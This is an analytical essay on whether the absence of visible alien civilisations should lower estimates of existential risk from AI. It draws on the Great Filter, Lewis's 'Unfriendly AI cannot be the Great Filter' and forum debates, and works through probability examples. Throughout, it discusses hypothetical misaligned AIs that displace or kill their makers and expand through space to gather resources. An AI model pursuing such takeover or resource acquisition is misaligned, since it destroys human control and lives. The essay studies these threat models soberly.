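# Whether the absence of visible aliens should lower estimates of existential risk from AI

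## The silent sky, the Great Filter and what "AI risk" adds up

Astronomers have found no civilisation beyond Earth and nothing that one might have built. This observation is called the Fermi silence, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It has long been part of arguments about how common life is, and also of arguments about humanity's future, because whatever has prevented visible civilisations elsewhere might still lie ahead for humans.

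Many people who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, expect a sufficiently capable system to displace its makers and then spread through space in search of matter and energy. If civilisations often ended that way, some of the machines ought to be visible by now, but astronomers see none. Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whether the absence of visible machines should lower estimates of that risk depends partly on what one counts as AI risk.

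### What the silence consists of

The oldest part of the evidence is that nobody from elsewhere has settled the solar system, though there has been ample time to do so. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of proposed signs of alien technology, cites estimates that a civilisation travelling well below the speed of light could explore the galaxy's disk in 50 million to one billion years. A craft moving at a tenth of light speed crosses the Milky Way in about a million years, so there has been time for about 4,500 crossings since the Earth formed 4.5 billion years ago. By one estimate, three quarters of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun. A single civilisation would have been enough to settle the solar system, particularly if its probes could mine local material and copy themselves.

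Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 used this kind of reasoning to conclude that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues call the inference flawed because nobody has searched systematically for probes or for traces of old visits. That objection is fair for small objects but much weaker for large-scale settlement. The economist Robin Hanson made roughly the right distinction in *The Great Filter* (1998). He argued that small colonies in the asteroid belt would be hard to detect, but that humanity would know by now if aliens had colonised the Earth, restructured most of the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart.

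Radio searches have found no aliens either. Breakthrough Listen, which began in 2015 with $100 million committed over ten years, found one signal that passed every test its team then had, in observations of Proxima Centauri, the star nearest the Sun. The team later found similar signals with the telescope pointing elsewhere and concluded that the source was human, as MacMahon and Czech (2026) recount in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*. A separate team at the University of California, Los Angeles, listened to more than 70,000 stars over ten years and traced all of its 100 million candidate signals to human technology. According to Universe Today's *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard*, the result implies that fewer than one in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light years has a transmitter strong enough for that search to detect. The largest search by number of stars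 used the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa to observe 18 galaxy clusters containing nearly two trillion stars. None of its 6.3 million signals was a credible candidate, Último Segundo reported in *Cientistas procuram alienígenas em quase 2 trilhões de estrelas* (2026). At such distances, though, the search could detect only an enormously powerful transmitter. Of all the evidence, radio silence matters least for AI, since a machine civilisation could fill a galaxy without broadcasting anything.

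A civilisation that captures starlight, for instance with a swarm of solar collectors around each star (a "Dyson sphere"), must eventually release the energy as heat, which would be visible as infrared radiation. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies and found no heat that stars, dust and black holes could not account for. They also added artificial signals to the data to measure how many their method would detect. From this they infer, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

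That limit is loose because 129 galaxies is a small sample. Curtis and colleagues describe earlier searches that covered far more galaxies with less sensitive methods. One examined about 100,000 infrared sources, but could exclude only civilisations that intercept more than about half of a galaxy's light. Another covered roughly three million galaxies, but looked only for galaxies completely enclosed behind a very cold screen. Within the Milky Way, a few stars have an infrared glow consistent with a Dyson sphere. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) followed up two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. One proposed explanation for the glow is dusty galaxies in the background.

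### The Great Filter

Hanson's essay listed nine steps on the path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space: a suitable star system, a self-reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an explosion of colonisation. We see nothing that has completed the whole path, so at least one step must be very improbable. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so unlikely that a given piece of dead matter will complete the path.

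A little arithmetic shows why its position matters. Let *N* be the number of star systems in view, *p* the chance that one of them produces a civilisation at humanity's stage, and *f* the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand visibly. The expected number of visible expansions is then

*N* × *p* × *f*

and the silence suggests that this number is not much more than one. (Hanson's appendix reaches the same condition with an integral that allows for distance and the travel time of light.) With about 10²² stars, *p* × *f* cannot be much above 10⁻²². The silence by itself does not reveal how the improbability divides between the two factors. If *p* is around 10⁻²², the filter is early: it acts before humanity's stage, and *f* can be as high as one likes. If one star system in a hundred gets as far as humanity has, the filter is late, and *f* can be no more than about 10⁻²⁰.

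Humanity is, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary member of the class to which *f* applies, so a late filter would mean that humanity will almost certainly never spread through space either. Hanson gave the same figure in a 1996 mailing-list message, *Re: The Great Filter*, where he called a one in 10²⁰ chance of starting a wave of colonisation terrifying for anyone who hopes for one. By the same reasoning, finding independent life on Mars would be bad news, because it would show that the early steps are easy and make a late filter more likely. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, recall that the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped for this reason that Mars would prove sterile.

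Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. His illustration has eleven hard steps, each with odds of about one in a hundred, which together give odds of 10⁻²². Ten of the steps lie in the past. The eleventh is the chance that a civilisation like humanity's neither destroys itself nor permanently bans colonisation. Even with this mostly early filter, 99% of civilisations at humanity's stage fail, but their failure accounts for only two of the 22 factors of ten. A danger can therefore destroy nearly every civilisation that faces it and still explain very little of the silence. To account for most of the filter, a late step would have to stop civilisations more uniformly than any familiar disaster does. Hanson observed that even if war or ecological collapse spared only one world in a million, most of the filter would still need another explanation.

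### Five ways a civilisation can end up

A late filter stops civilisations from expanding but need not destroy them. Hanson allowed, for example, that interstellar travel may be impossible, in which case humanity has a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system. An argument from the silence to AI risk therefore needs a more detailed list of outcomes. Here, a human-stage civilisation means a technological civilisation that is still advancing and cannot yet expand into space on a large scale. Visible expansion means spread that astronomers elsewhere could notice, whoever or whatever does the spreading.

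| Outcome | What happens | Visible expansion? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | The civilisation spreads through space, or machines do so as it intended | Yes | No |
| Misaligned expansion | An AI displaces its makers and spreads in pursuit of goals they did not intend | Yes | Yes, from AI |
| Quiet AI failure | AI causes the catastrophe, through misalignment or misuse, and nothing expands visibly afterwards | No | Yes, from AI |
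| Catastrophe without AI | War, disease, ecological collapse or some other disaster ends the civilisation's prospects, and AI is not the cause | No | Yes, from something else |
| Quiet survival | The civilisation lasts and does well but never expands visibly | No | No |

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do catastrophic harm.

Some cases are borderline. If an AI kills its makers and then stops, the outcome is as bad for the victims as misaligned expansion, but no distant astronomer could see it. It therefore belongs under quiet AI failure, and the silence is no direct evidence against it. *The Fermi paradox implies domination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this outcome requires a rather special AI, one that chooses both to eradicate its makers and to keep its own footprint small. In the discussion under Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016),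 a commenter called turchin pointed out that an AI might launch self-replicating probes before it breaks down, and that the probes would carry on without it. If they consumed enough to be noticeable, the case would become misaligned expansion, because the classification depends on what leaves the home planet and not on what happens to the AI that sent it.

If terrorists use an AI system to help design a pathogen that ends civilisation, a specialist in pandemics might well count this as biological risk, since the deaths come from a disease. By the definitions above, it is misuse, and so a quiet AI failure, if civilisation would have survived without the AI's help. The choice of category changes the estimate of AI risk, but not the probability of the catastrophe or what the sky would look like.

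A disaster in a world full of AI also doesn't always count as an AI disaster. In *The Great Filter hypothesis*, Dougan (2026) proposes that intelligent species learn to control their reproduction and then dwindle away, while machines take over more of the work. In this account, the machines are only tools and stop working once their makers are extinct. The extinction would not count as an AI disaster, even though AI was widespread at the time.

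A late filter need not be a catastrophe, because a civilisation could remain stable and stay at home. Wilman and colleagues suggest that civilisations may tend to settle at a constant population and energy use. They note that on Earth, solar panels covering less than a tenth of the land could supply a population several times today's with 75 gigajoules per person a year, enough for a high quality of life. Such a society would count as filtered out in Hanson's scheme, but most people would consider it a success. The same might be true of a civilisation that sends out a few discreet probes and archives. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes this kind of quiet expansion as rational for a civilisation that wants to preserve life and knowledge.

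An AI that keeps its makers alive but forbids them to expand is harder to classify. *The Fermi paradox implies domination* regards this outcome as more likely than eradication. Whether it counts as quiet survival or quiet AI failure depends on how much the makers have lost, which is a value judgement that astronomical observations can't settle.

### What "doom" runs together

People who give a single probability of "doom" may mean any of three quantities. The narrowest is the risk of misaligned expansion. Total AI risk adds quiet AI failure, and overall existential risk also adds catastrophe without AI. Someone who assigns 15% to misaligned expansion, 5% to quiet AI failure and 10% to catastrophe without AI could report doom as 15%, 20% or 30%, depending on which quantity they mean.

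The three figures need not change together. Suppose this person lowers their probability of misaligned expansion by five percentage points. If those points go to quiet AI failure, total AI risk stays at 20%. If they go to catastrophe without AI, total AI risk falls to 15% but overall existential risk stays at 30%. Both risks fall only if the points go to a good outcome, such as quiet survival.

One claim is that the silence only reallocates probability, making misaligned expansion less likely and AI failures that leave nothing visible, misuse, or disasters without AI correspondingly more likely. A rival claim is that it lowers the total, so anyone who had ignored the silence should now think AI less dangerous. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because "the total" can mean total AI risk or overall existential risk, and a shift towards disasters without AI lowers total AI risk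 but not overall existential risk.

A similar ambiguity affects *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), an essay on Gregory Lewis's website building on Hanson's remark that an unfriendly AI should be visible. It concludes that the silence seems to be substantial evidence for reducing the share of existential risk that people attribute to AI. That share could fall because the estimated risk from AI falls or because estimates of other risks rise.

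The silence may instead change almost nothing, because life may be so rare that we should expect an empty sky anyway. According to a summary of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, the lack of obvious aliens is therefore not strong evidence for humanity's doom. The silence may also raise overall existential risk. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the LessWrong version of Lewis's essay, noted that a late filter which AI does not explain would point to an unidentified danger ahead, much likelier than a runaway AI. Total AI risk would rise too if AI itself silences civilisations, as the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024. Wilman and colleagues describe his suggestion that superintelligent machines arrive before a species has settled other planets and could end its technological civilisation within 100 to 200 years.

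## Why silence counts against expanding AI, and equally against expanding people

Hanson had already noticed a problem with Garrett's suggestion. In a blog post that Lewis quotes in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, Hanson wrote that even people who think the hard steps probably lie in the past must allow a substantial chance of "disaster" ahead. He added that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". ("Unfriendly" was then the usual word for what people now call misaligned.) An AI that kills its makers and takes over their galaxy replaces one civilisation that might have expanded with another that does, so it doesn't explain why the sky looks empty.

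Hanson used "disaster" to mean anything that destroys humanity's ability or inclination to make visible use of the resources in the sky, so an AI that exterminates humanity and then rebuilds the galaxy does not count. His remark therefore limits what a late filter can consist of, but it doesn't directly establish how likely AI is to kill people.

### The argument and what follows from it

Lewis, whose essay was on LessWrong by December 2012, used the remark to draw a conclusion about AI risk. He credits Katja Grace with a longer treatment a couple of years earlier. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

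1. Misaligned AIs that displace their makers usually go on to spread through space.
2. Such a spread would be visible from Earth, or would have reached the Earth by now.
3. Other human-stage civilisations run roughly the risk that humanity runs.
4. Astronomers see no such spread, and nothing has arrived.

Let *m* be the chance that a human-stage civilisation ends in misaligned expansion, with *N* and *p* as in the earlier formula. Astronomers should then see about *N* × *p* × *m* misaligned expansions. They see none, so the product can't be much more than one. That doesn't show that *m* is small, because *p* could be small instead. With 10²² stars, someone who thinks that one civilisation in ten ends this way can keep that view by accepting that *p* is no more than about 10⁻²¹.

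The LessWrong post *The Great Filter isn't magic either* describes the filter as an extreme case of the "outside view", which means judging by results rather than by the details of a model. If a model predicts a galaxy full of visible life, the model is wrong, however reliable its parts seem. But we can't tell from the silence which part is wrong. It could be the estimate of AI risk or of how often intelligent life arises.

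Lewis saw this, and added to his essay that believing the Great Filter lies ahead conflicts with believing that unfriendly AI is a major existential risk. The two beliefs do conflict, but only if the AI expands. If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached humanity's stage without producing an expanding AI, so such AIs can't be the main danger. Believing that they are the main danger therefore means accepting that few civilisations have reached humanity's stage and that most of the filter lies behind.

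Lewis hedged even his limited conclusion about AI's share of existential risk. He said he could not work out how to reason from humanity's own existence, and he gave an example in which the argument fails. In the example, a planet has a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of getting safely through the arrival of superintelligent AI. The expected number of civilisations among 10²² stars is then only 10⁻⁷⁸. Someone certain of these figures has no reason to lower AI's share of the risk, because the share falls only for people who give some weight to a late filter.

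### Whether a misaligned AI would expand

A cruder version of the argument had appeared on LessWrong in 2011. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argued that, if life is not unique to Earth, even one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should have left traces. The post highlighted the absence of "paper-clippers", AIs that turn everything within reach into some trivial product, and suggested that unfriendly AI might therefore not be the most dangerous existential risk. It also complained that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an unlimited source of novelty.

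A comment on that post, *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, said that most AIs capable of superhuman intelligence but with simple goals would just "bob up and down as slowly as possible". This may be a reason for optimism about AI, but it weakens the argument that the absence of visible aliens should lower estimates of AI risk. If most superhuman AIs would stay where they are, the absence of paper-clippers is roughly what we would expect, whether or not such AIs usually kill their makers first.

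AI is usually expected to expand because gathering resources serves almost any goal. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* called acquiring unlimited matter and energy a basic drive of AI, which programmers would have to penalise explicitly to prevent. If so, an AI that did not expand into space would probably be a failed attempt at a friendly AI.

Another participant tried to construct an exception. Suppose people instruct an AI to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It could stimulate everyone's brain directly, work out how to blow up the Sun, and shut down with its task complete. Someone replied that an AI that maximises its probability of success would not shut down. With very little effort, it could send out probes and use the resources they gathered to make sure the Sun stayed destroyed, in case its method had failed or aliens repaired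 the damage. A goal that looks finite can therefore still lead to expansion, because the AI would always have some doubt left to remove about whether it had succeeded.

This reply applies only to an AI that cares about tiny improvements in its chance of success, and an engineer could in principle build one that stops once success is likely enough. The reply also doesn't cover an example from the thread, an AI whose goal requires living humans but forbids it to create any, because that AI has nothing left to do once the humans are dead.

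However, exceptions like these would have to be nearly universal to explain the silence. If a billion civilisations had produced misaligned AIs and 99% of the AIs had stayed at home, ten million would still have expanded. When civilisations are common, the argument therefore doesn't need misaligned AIs to "usually" expand. That premise matters more for estimating the risk to humans, because if someone expects most misaligned AIs to stay at home, the silence is relevant to a smaller share of their risk estimate.

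### Whether astronomers would notice

Hanson argued in his 1998 essay that expansion should be conspicuous, because expanding life would fill nearly every niche with usable matter or energy, including backwater systems like the Sun's. Once the colonies had spread too far for a single disaster such as a supernova to destroy them all, only another expanding civilisation could stop them. If one colony failed, its neighbours would try again there. Distant colonies would also be hard to keep uniform without faster-than-light communication, so a policy of restraint in one place would not bind the others.

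Some of Lewis's readers doubted that anything can expand so far. One thought that the universe might be hospitable to life and its products only in small, isolated regions. Another suggested that the smallest industrial system able to maintain itself away from a living planet might be too large to fit into a starship. Defenders of the argument pointed out that humans were already sending probes out of the solar system in the 1970s. That answers at most half the objection, since a probe can coast between stars without being able to build anything when it arrives. If the objection is right, it applies equally to people and AIs, and it doesn't settle what an AI that can't expand would do to its makers.

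Potential expanders might also hide from one another. One participant in the thread imagined 100 players in separate rooms, none of whom knows which of them is the strongest. Each must choose to expand or hide. If the strongest expands, it takes a large prize and the others get nothing. If the strongest hides, all the hiders get a small prize and the expanders get nothing. When everyone else is hiding, a player who expands has a one in 100 chance of being the strongest, so expanding is the better choice only if the large prize is worth more than 100 times the small one. A civilisation that values resources in proportion to their quantity would expand, since a galaxy contains far more than 100 times the resources of one star system. A cautious civilisation might prefer to survive in hiding.

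The game shows that general silence can be stable, but a civilisation can't easily grow while hiding. As another participant noted, a civilisation that harvests energy from stars gives off heat that is visible from far away and hard to conceal. To stay hidden, a civilisation must therefore forgo most of what it could have gained, and general silence requires nearly every civilisation to do the same.

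A stranger possibility in the same thread is that an expanding intelligence took over this part of the universe long ago, and that what people take for the laws of physics is its work. The person who proposed this warned against giving it much weight, because it requires an agent whose goals happen to produce exactly the physics we observe.

### Expansion at nearly the speed of light

A more serious objection is that an expanding civilisation might be visible only briefly before it arrived. The closer its speed is to that of light, the less warning anyone in its path gets. The participant who raised this under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* proposed tiny self-replicating probes travelling at 99.9% of light speed, which would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind their own light. People can ask about empty skies only on planets that nobody has yet dismantled for materials, so they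 should expect to see an empty sky even if expanding AIs are common. However, nobody in the thread had a convincing way to slow such a probe down at its destination.

*Once we can see them, it's too late*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, describes a later model of Hanson's with the same feature. In it, civilisations expand as spheres, and a search can succeed only in the short interval between the arrival of the nearest sphere's light and the arrival of the sphere.

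It is easy to work out how much speed this explanation needs. Suppose that expanders start at random places in space and spread at a fraction *β* of the speed of light, and ignore the expansion of the universe. One that started *t* years ago is visible to anybody within *t* light-years and has already reached everybody within *βt* light-years. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so among all the expanders whose light has had time to reach the Earth, the share that have not yet arrived is

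1 − *β*³

At half the speed of light, this share is 87.5%, and almost every expander should be visible before it gets here. The share falls to 27% at 90% of the speed of light and to only 3% at 99%.

Suppose a theory predicts that light from an average of ten expanders should have reached the Earth, with each starting independently and spreading at 99% of light speed. The chance that none is visible and none has arrived is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. But given that none has arrived, the chance of seeing none is 74%. So the theory looks very implausible if the Earth's undisturbed state counts as evidence, but still plausible if we take that state for granted.

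The best reply in the thread argued that if intelligent life were common and expanded quickly, expanders would soon occupy most of the places where new civilisations might otherwise evolve. Few civilisations would then arise alone late in the universe's history, and the great majority of those with empty skies would live much earlier. Aliens who settled the Earth would have prevented humans from observing anything, just as surely as visible aliens would have changed what humans observe. The reply added that this holds whether one counts the number of observers who see what humans see or their proportion among all observers.

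The proponent of fast expansion still held that a randomly chosen young civilisation should expect an empty sky, but he granted that most such civilisations should be early ones, and that humanity's apparent lateness was therefore a problem for his view. This concession seems right, because near-light speed explains why nobody sees the expanders coming, but not why none of them arrived during the Earth's first 4.5 billion years. Their absence over that time is still evidence against expansion being common, though its strength depends on the rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

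Another participant compared the visibility argument to denying that giant asteroids are dangerous because none has wiped out the people making the argument. The comparison holds only if the AI expands at close to the speed of light, so that it arrives almost as soon as it can be seen. Observers would see a slower expansion in other galaxies long before it endangered them.

### Whether other civilisations share the risk

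The remaining premise is that humanity is typical. Garrett relies on it too. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, he assumes that if humans can build AI and begin the process that leads to superintelligence, other civilisations can do the same. A hundred civilisations might differ in biology and politics, but they would all build computers under the same laws of physics, so it would be odd if only the human attempt carried a serious risk of misalignment.

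The harder question is whether other civilisations exist at all. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a LessWrong post that invokes Copernicus, offers humanity's typicality as a reason for reassurance. In the discussion, this argument carries a condition, "provided we are not the only ones like us to begin with". If humanity is the only civilisation in view, it cannot infer anything about its own fate from the fate of others.

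### Aligned expansion is just as visible

None of the premises depends on the AI being misaligned. People who settle the galaxy with the help of obedient machines also need matter and energy, and their solar collectors would give off as much heat as a misaligned AI's. Astronomers have found no sign of such settlers either. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* inferred that any superintelligent AI, friendly or unfriendly, would spread intelligence through the universe. If so, someone who believes in a late filter should conclude that most civilisations perish before they build either kind.

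In the notation above, let *a* be the chance that a human-stage civilisation ends in aligned expansion. The expected number of visible expansions is

*N* × *p* × (*a* + *m*)

and the probability of silence depends on *a* and *m* only through their sum. The silence is evidence that the sum is small, or that *p* is. It carries no information about how the sum divides between the two.

Suppose someone starts with a 15% chance of misaligned expansion, a 45% chance of aligned expansion and a 40% chance that nothing expands, then decides that the silence should halve the chance of expansion of any kind. The chance of misaligned expansion, a disaster, falls to 7.5%, and the chance of aligned expansion, which many people regard as the best possible future, falls to 22.5%. If humanity's descendants or their machines do spread through space, the odds are still three to one that they do so as intended.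 The chance that nothing expands rises by 30 percentage points to 70%, and whether the person should feel safer depends entirely on which of the outcomes without expansion become more likely.

The ratio can change in two ways, the first of which is a difference in visibility. A species that evolved among rivals might value restraint or respect for others' territory, and might pass those values on to its machines. A misaligned AI's accidental goal is less likely to include them. Misaligned AIs would then be somewhat more visible than aligned ones, and the silence would be somewhat stronger evidence against them. The effect is small unless nearly all aligned civilisations hold back, because those that don't are still just as visible.

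The ratio also changes if a person's beliefs about expansion and misalignment are correlated. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first. On the first, AI advances explosively, 90% of civilisations expand, and 80% of those expansions are misaligned. On the second, AI advances slowly, 10% expand, and 20% of those expansions are misaligned. Misaligned AIs then account for 74% of the total chance of expansion. If the silence shifts the odds to four to one in favour of slow progress, their share falls to 62%. For someone who thinks misalignment is more likely in the slow world, the share rises instead. The symmetry is therefore a reasonable starting point, but particular beliefs about AI can shift the ratio in either direction.

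### Why AI makes the puzzle worse

People who worried about AI had mostly accepted Hanson's point before Lewis wrote. His essay's main example of a group that saw AI as the leading existential threat was the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that worked on the danger of AI. A commenter writing as a member of the institute's circle replied that its rationalists had always believed that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the Great Filter. A civilisation without AI may find starflight too slow or too expensive. Superintelligent machines would make it cheaper, whoever controls them, so the more achievable such machines are, the more surprising it is that we see no aliens.

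Another commenter asked who had ever claimed that AI explains the silence. That explanation has to replace the claim that all biological civilisations refrain from colonising the galaxy with an equally sweeping claim about robotic ones. The person asked could find plenty of refutations but no serious advocate. Advocates have appeared since. *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) took up the idea while discussing what astrobiology can teach the intelligence community, and Garrett made his proposal the following year. Hanson's remark rules out any version of the idea in which the AI goes on to expand.

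The commenter who inferred an unidentified danger ahead was told that assuming a late filter is "both uncertain and decisive if made". The assumption is uncertain because the filter may be early. *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), a post by Carl Shulman, shows how decisive it is.

Shulman starts from a story used by the philosophers Gibbard and Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to find him. Death had already taken account of whatever the man would decide. A late filter is similar. If almost every civilisation like humanity fails to reach the stars, then almost none adopts a strategy that works, so humanity's adoption of a strategy is strong evidence that it will fail. The exception would be a very good plan that is also extremely unusual, perhaps because a fluke made it possible. Knowing about the Great Filter would not be unusual enough,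 since plenty of doomed civilisations presumably knew about it too.

Assuming a late filter lowers forecasts of misaligned expansion just as much. Misaligned expansion can't be likelier than expansion of any kind, and a late filter may limit the chance of any expansion to about one in 10²⁰. If it does, no argument about the goals of machines could justify an estimate of 10% for misaligned expansion. The visibility argument depends almost entirely on the premise that the filter is late, so it can be no stronger than the case for that premise.

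In August 2014 Stuart Armstrong argued that either the Great Filter is early or AI is hard. A civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must act before civilisations build it. If AI is easy, humanity could already have built it or might be about to, which leaves almost no room for a filter between the present and AI, so the filter must lie in the past. Progress since 2014 has made it much less plausible that AI is hard, so an early filter is now the more likely option. The silence is also least reassuring about AI if the filter is early, because a shortage of civilisations explains it whatever AI does to the few that exist.

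Armstrong's dilemma does not account for AIs that could colonise the universe but might not do so. It also assumes that nothing stops civilisations just before they build AI. A filter at that point would have to stop nearly all of them within perhaps a few decades, even though they presumably develop dangerous technologies in different orders and some would reach AI first.

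## Where the probability goes: when the total falls, stays or rises

If the absence of visible aliens makes visible expansion less likely, other outcomes must become more likely. The effect on total AI risk therefore depends on what happens to civilisations that don't expand. Two hypotheses are enough to work out this effect. Under the ordinary-world hypothesis, a human-stage civilisation has a substantial chance of expanding visibly, whether its members or an AI control it. Under the quiet-world hypothesis, almost no human-stage civilisation ever expands visibly, for whatever reason.

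### How the silence shifts the odds

An empty sky is practically certain in a quiet world, however many civilisations there are. Let *r* be the probability of an empty sky in an ordinary world, which is roughly the chance that civilisations are too rare for any to be seen. Observing an empty sky multiplies the odds of a quiet world by 1/*r*. If *r* is 0.1, an empty sky is ten times as likely in a quiet world as in an ordinary one, so observing it multiplies the odds by ten.

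*r* also includes the chance that astronomers have missed signs of aliens. A commenter on *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* pointed out that the best catalogue of individual stars in the Milky Way covers only about 1% of them, and that surveys have checked far fewer for the heat of a Dyson sphere. This makes *r* larger for civilisations that stay around a few stars, but makes little difference for those that spread through whole galaxies, because they would probably have reached the solar system by now.

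Suppose someone gives the quiet world a probability *q* before taking the sky into account. Afterwards the probability is

*Q* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*)

Let *x* be the chance that humanity suffers an AI catastrophe if the world is ordinary, and *y* the chance if it is quiet. Total AI risk is (1 − *q*) × *x* + *q* × *y* before the silence and (1 − *Q*) × *x* + *Q* × *y* after it. The change is therefore

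(*Q* − *q*) × (*y* − *x*)

*Q* is larger than *q* whenever *r* is less than one, so the direction of the change depends only on *y* − *x*. Total AI risk falls exactly when an AI catastrophe is less likely in the quiet world than in the ordinary one. Overall existential risk falls exactly when catastrophe of any kind is less likely there. The value of *r* affects only the size of these changes.

The calculation assumes that the silence matters to humanity's future only as evidence about which kind of world this is. That seems reasonable, because if the world is ordinary and the sky is empty because civilisations are rare, their rarity doesn't change how dangerous AI on Earth is. There is really a range of possible worlds between these two, but the simple version is enough to show what people disagree about.

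A quiet world has practically no misaligned expansion, so its AI risk is effectively just quiet AI failure. Total AI risk is therefore lower there than in the ordinary world, unless the chance of quiet AI failure is higher by at least the ordinary world's chance of misaligned expansion. Overall risk falls only if quiet survival is more likely in the quiet world than aligned expansion and quiet survival combined are in the ordinary world. That condition is hard to meet for anyone who thinks those two good outcomes are fairly likely in the ordinary world.

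### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, someone starts with a 5% probability for the quiet world and divides the outcomes as in the first two columns of figures below.

| | If the world is ordinary | If the world is quiet | Before the silence | After, with *r* = 0.4 | After, with *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned expansion | 25% | 0% | 23.75% | 22.1% | 4.0% |
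| Quiet AI failure | 5% | 20% | 5.75% | 6.7% | 17.6% |
| Catastrophe without AI | 10% | 40% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 35.2% |
| Good outcomes | 60% | 40% | 59% | 57.7% | 43.2% |
| **Total AI risk** | 30% | 20% | 29.5% | 28.8% | 21.6% |
| **Overall existential risk** | 40% | 60% | 41% | 42.3% | 56.8% |

If *r* is 0.4, the probability of a quiet world rises from 5% to 11.6%, and total AI risk and overall risk each change by less than 1.5 percentage points. If *r* is 0.01, the probability of a quiet world rises to 84%. The probability of misaligned expansion falls by nearly 20 points, but that of quiet AI failure rises by about 12, so total AI risk falls by only about eight. Overall risk rises by almost 16 points, mainly because catastrophe without AI becomes three times as likely.

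So this person should now think that AI is less dangerous but that the future as a whole is more dangerous. The silence lowers their estimate of AI risk, even though most of the probability taken from misaligned expansion has gone to AI failures that leave nothing visible.

In the example, total AI risk can't fall below 20% however small *r* is, because that is the risk in a world known to be quiet. The silence can make someone certain that nobody expands, but they can't infer from it how the civilisations that don't expand end.

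One way to estimate risk in the quiet world is to take the ordinary world, delete the outcomes with visible expansion and scale up the rest. This assumes that whatever prevents expansion diverts civilisations to the other outcomes in proportion to how common those already were, and there is no general reason why it should. Suppose the good outcomes in the ordinary world are 55% aligned expansion and 5% quiet survival. Deleting both kinds of expansion leaves 5% quiet AI failure, 10% catastrophe without AI and 5% quiet survival, which scale up to 25%, 50% and 25%. AI risk would then be 25% in the quiet world, compared with 30% in the ordinary world, and overall risk would be 75%, compared with 40%.

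### Why the reason for the quiet matters

If the galaxy is quiet only because travel between the stars is impossible, an AI that would have displaced its makers and then spread through the galaxy may still displace them without leaving the solar system, which has plenty of matter and energy. The 25% chance of misaligned expansion becomes an extra 25% chance of quiet AI failure, and total AI risk remains at 30%. Civilisations that would have expanded safely survive quietly instead, so overall risk doesn't change either.

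The table below compares this case with three other extreme explanations, treating each explanation as the only possible one. It keeps the example's ordinary world, the 5% starting probability for the quiet world, and *r* = 0.01.

| Why nobody expands | Total AI risk, before and after the silence | Overall risk, before and after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Starflight is impossible | 30% → 30% | 40% → 40% |
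| Other disasters always strike before AI can | 28.5% → 4.8% | 43% → 90.4% |
| AI always destroys its makers and then fails or stops | 33.5% → 88.8% | 43% → 90.4% |
| Civilisations always flourish at home by choice | 28.5% → 4.8% | 38% → 6.4% |

In the first case, the silence only moves probability from visible AI catastrophes to invisible ones. This case requires a barrier that stops machines from leaving but not from taking over. In the second and fourth cases, the silence should lower estimates of the danger from AI, though only the fourth is good news. In the third, it is a reason to be much more afraid of AI.

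A realistic view mixes these explanations, and different mixtures can produce the same totals. In the worked example, the quiet world has a 20% chance of quiet AI failure. Someone could get that figure by thinking that AI destroys itself along with its makers in a fifth of cases, or by giving a 50% chance to starflight being impossible, which contributes 15 points, and only 5% to AI that fails after killing its makers. In the second case, most of the remaining AI risk comes from competent AIs that cannot travel between stars.

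The answer also depends on how dangerous someone already thought AI was. The following two cases use the quiet world of the worked example, with *r* = 0.01. A pessimist gives a 90% chance of AI catastrophe and a 5% chance of other catastrophes if the world is ordinary. The silence cuts the pessimist's total AI risk from 86.5% to 31.2%, and overall risk from about 93% to 66%. An optimist gives each kind of catastrophe a 5% chance if the world is ordinary. The same silence raises the optimist's total AI risk from 5.75% to 17.6%, and overall risk from 12.5% to 52%.

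Strong evidence for a quiet world would therefore bring the two closer to agreement. In practice, though, they might also disagree about the risk in a quiet world. A pessimist who thinks nearly any advanced AI kills its makers will expect the same in a quiet world, unless something destroys civilisations earlier or keeps them from building such an AI.

### An argument for not worrying about AI

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* makes one of the most confident arguments for reassurance. It relies on two rules of thumb, that humanity isn't special and that straight-line trends tend to continue. If AI keeps growing in power and takes over the Earth for its own purposes, a planet or star should eventually brighten, dim or disappear in ways that ordinary physics doesn't explain. If this can happen here, it should have happened in countless other places. Astronomers see nothing like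 this, so growth must reach some limit before it becomes visible.

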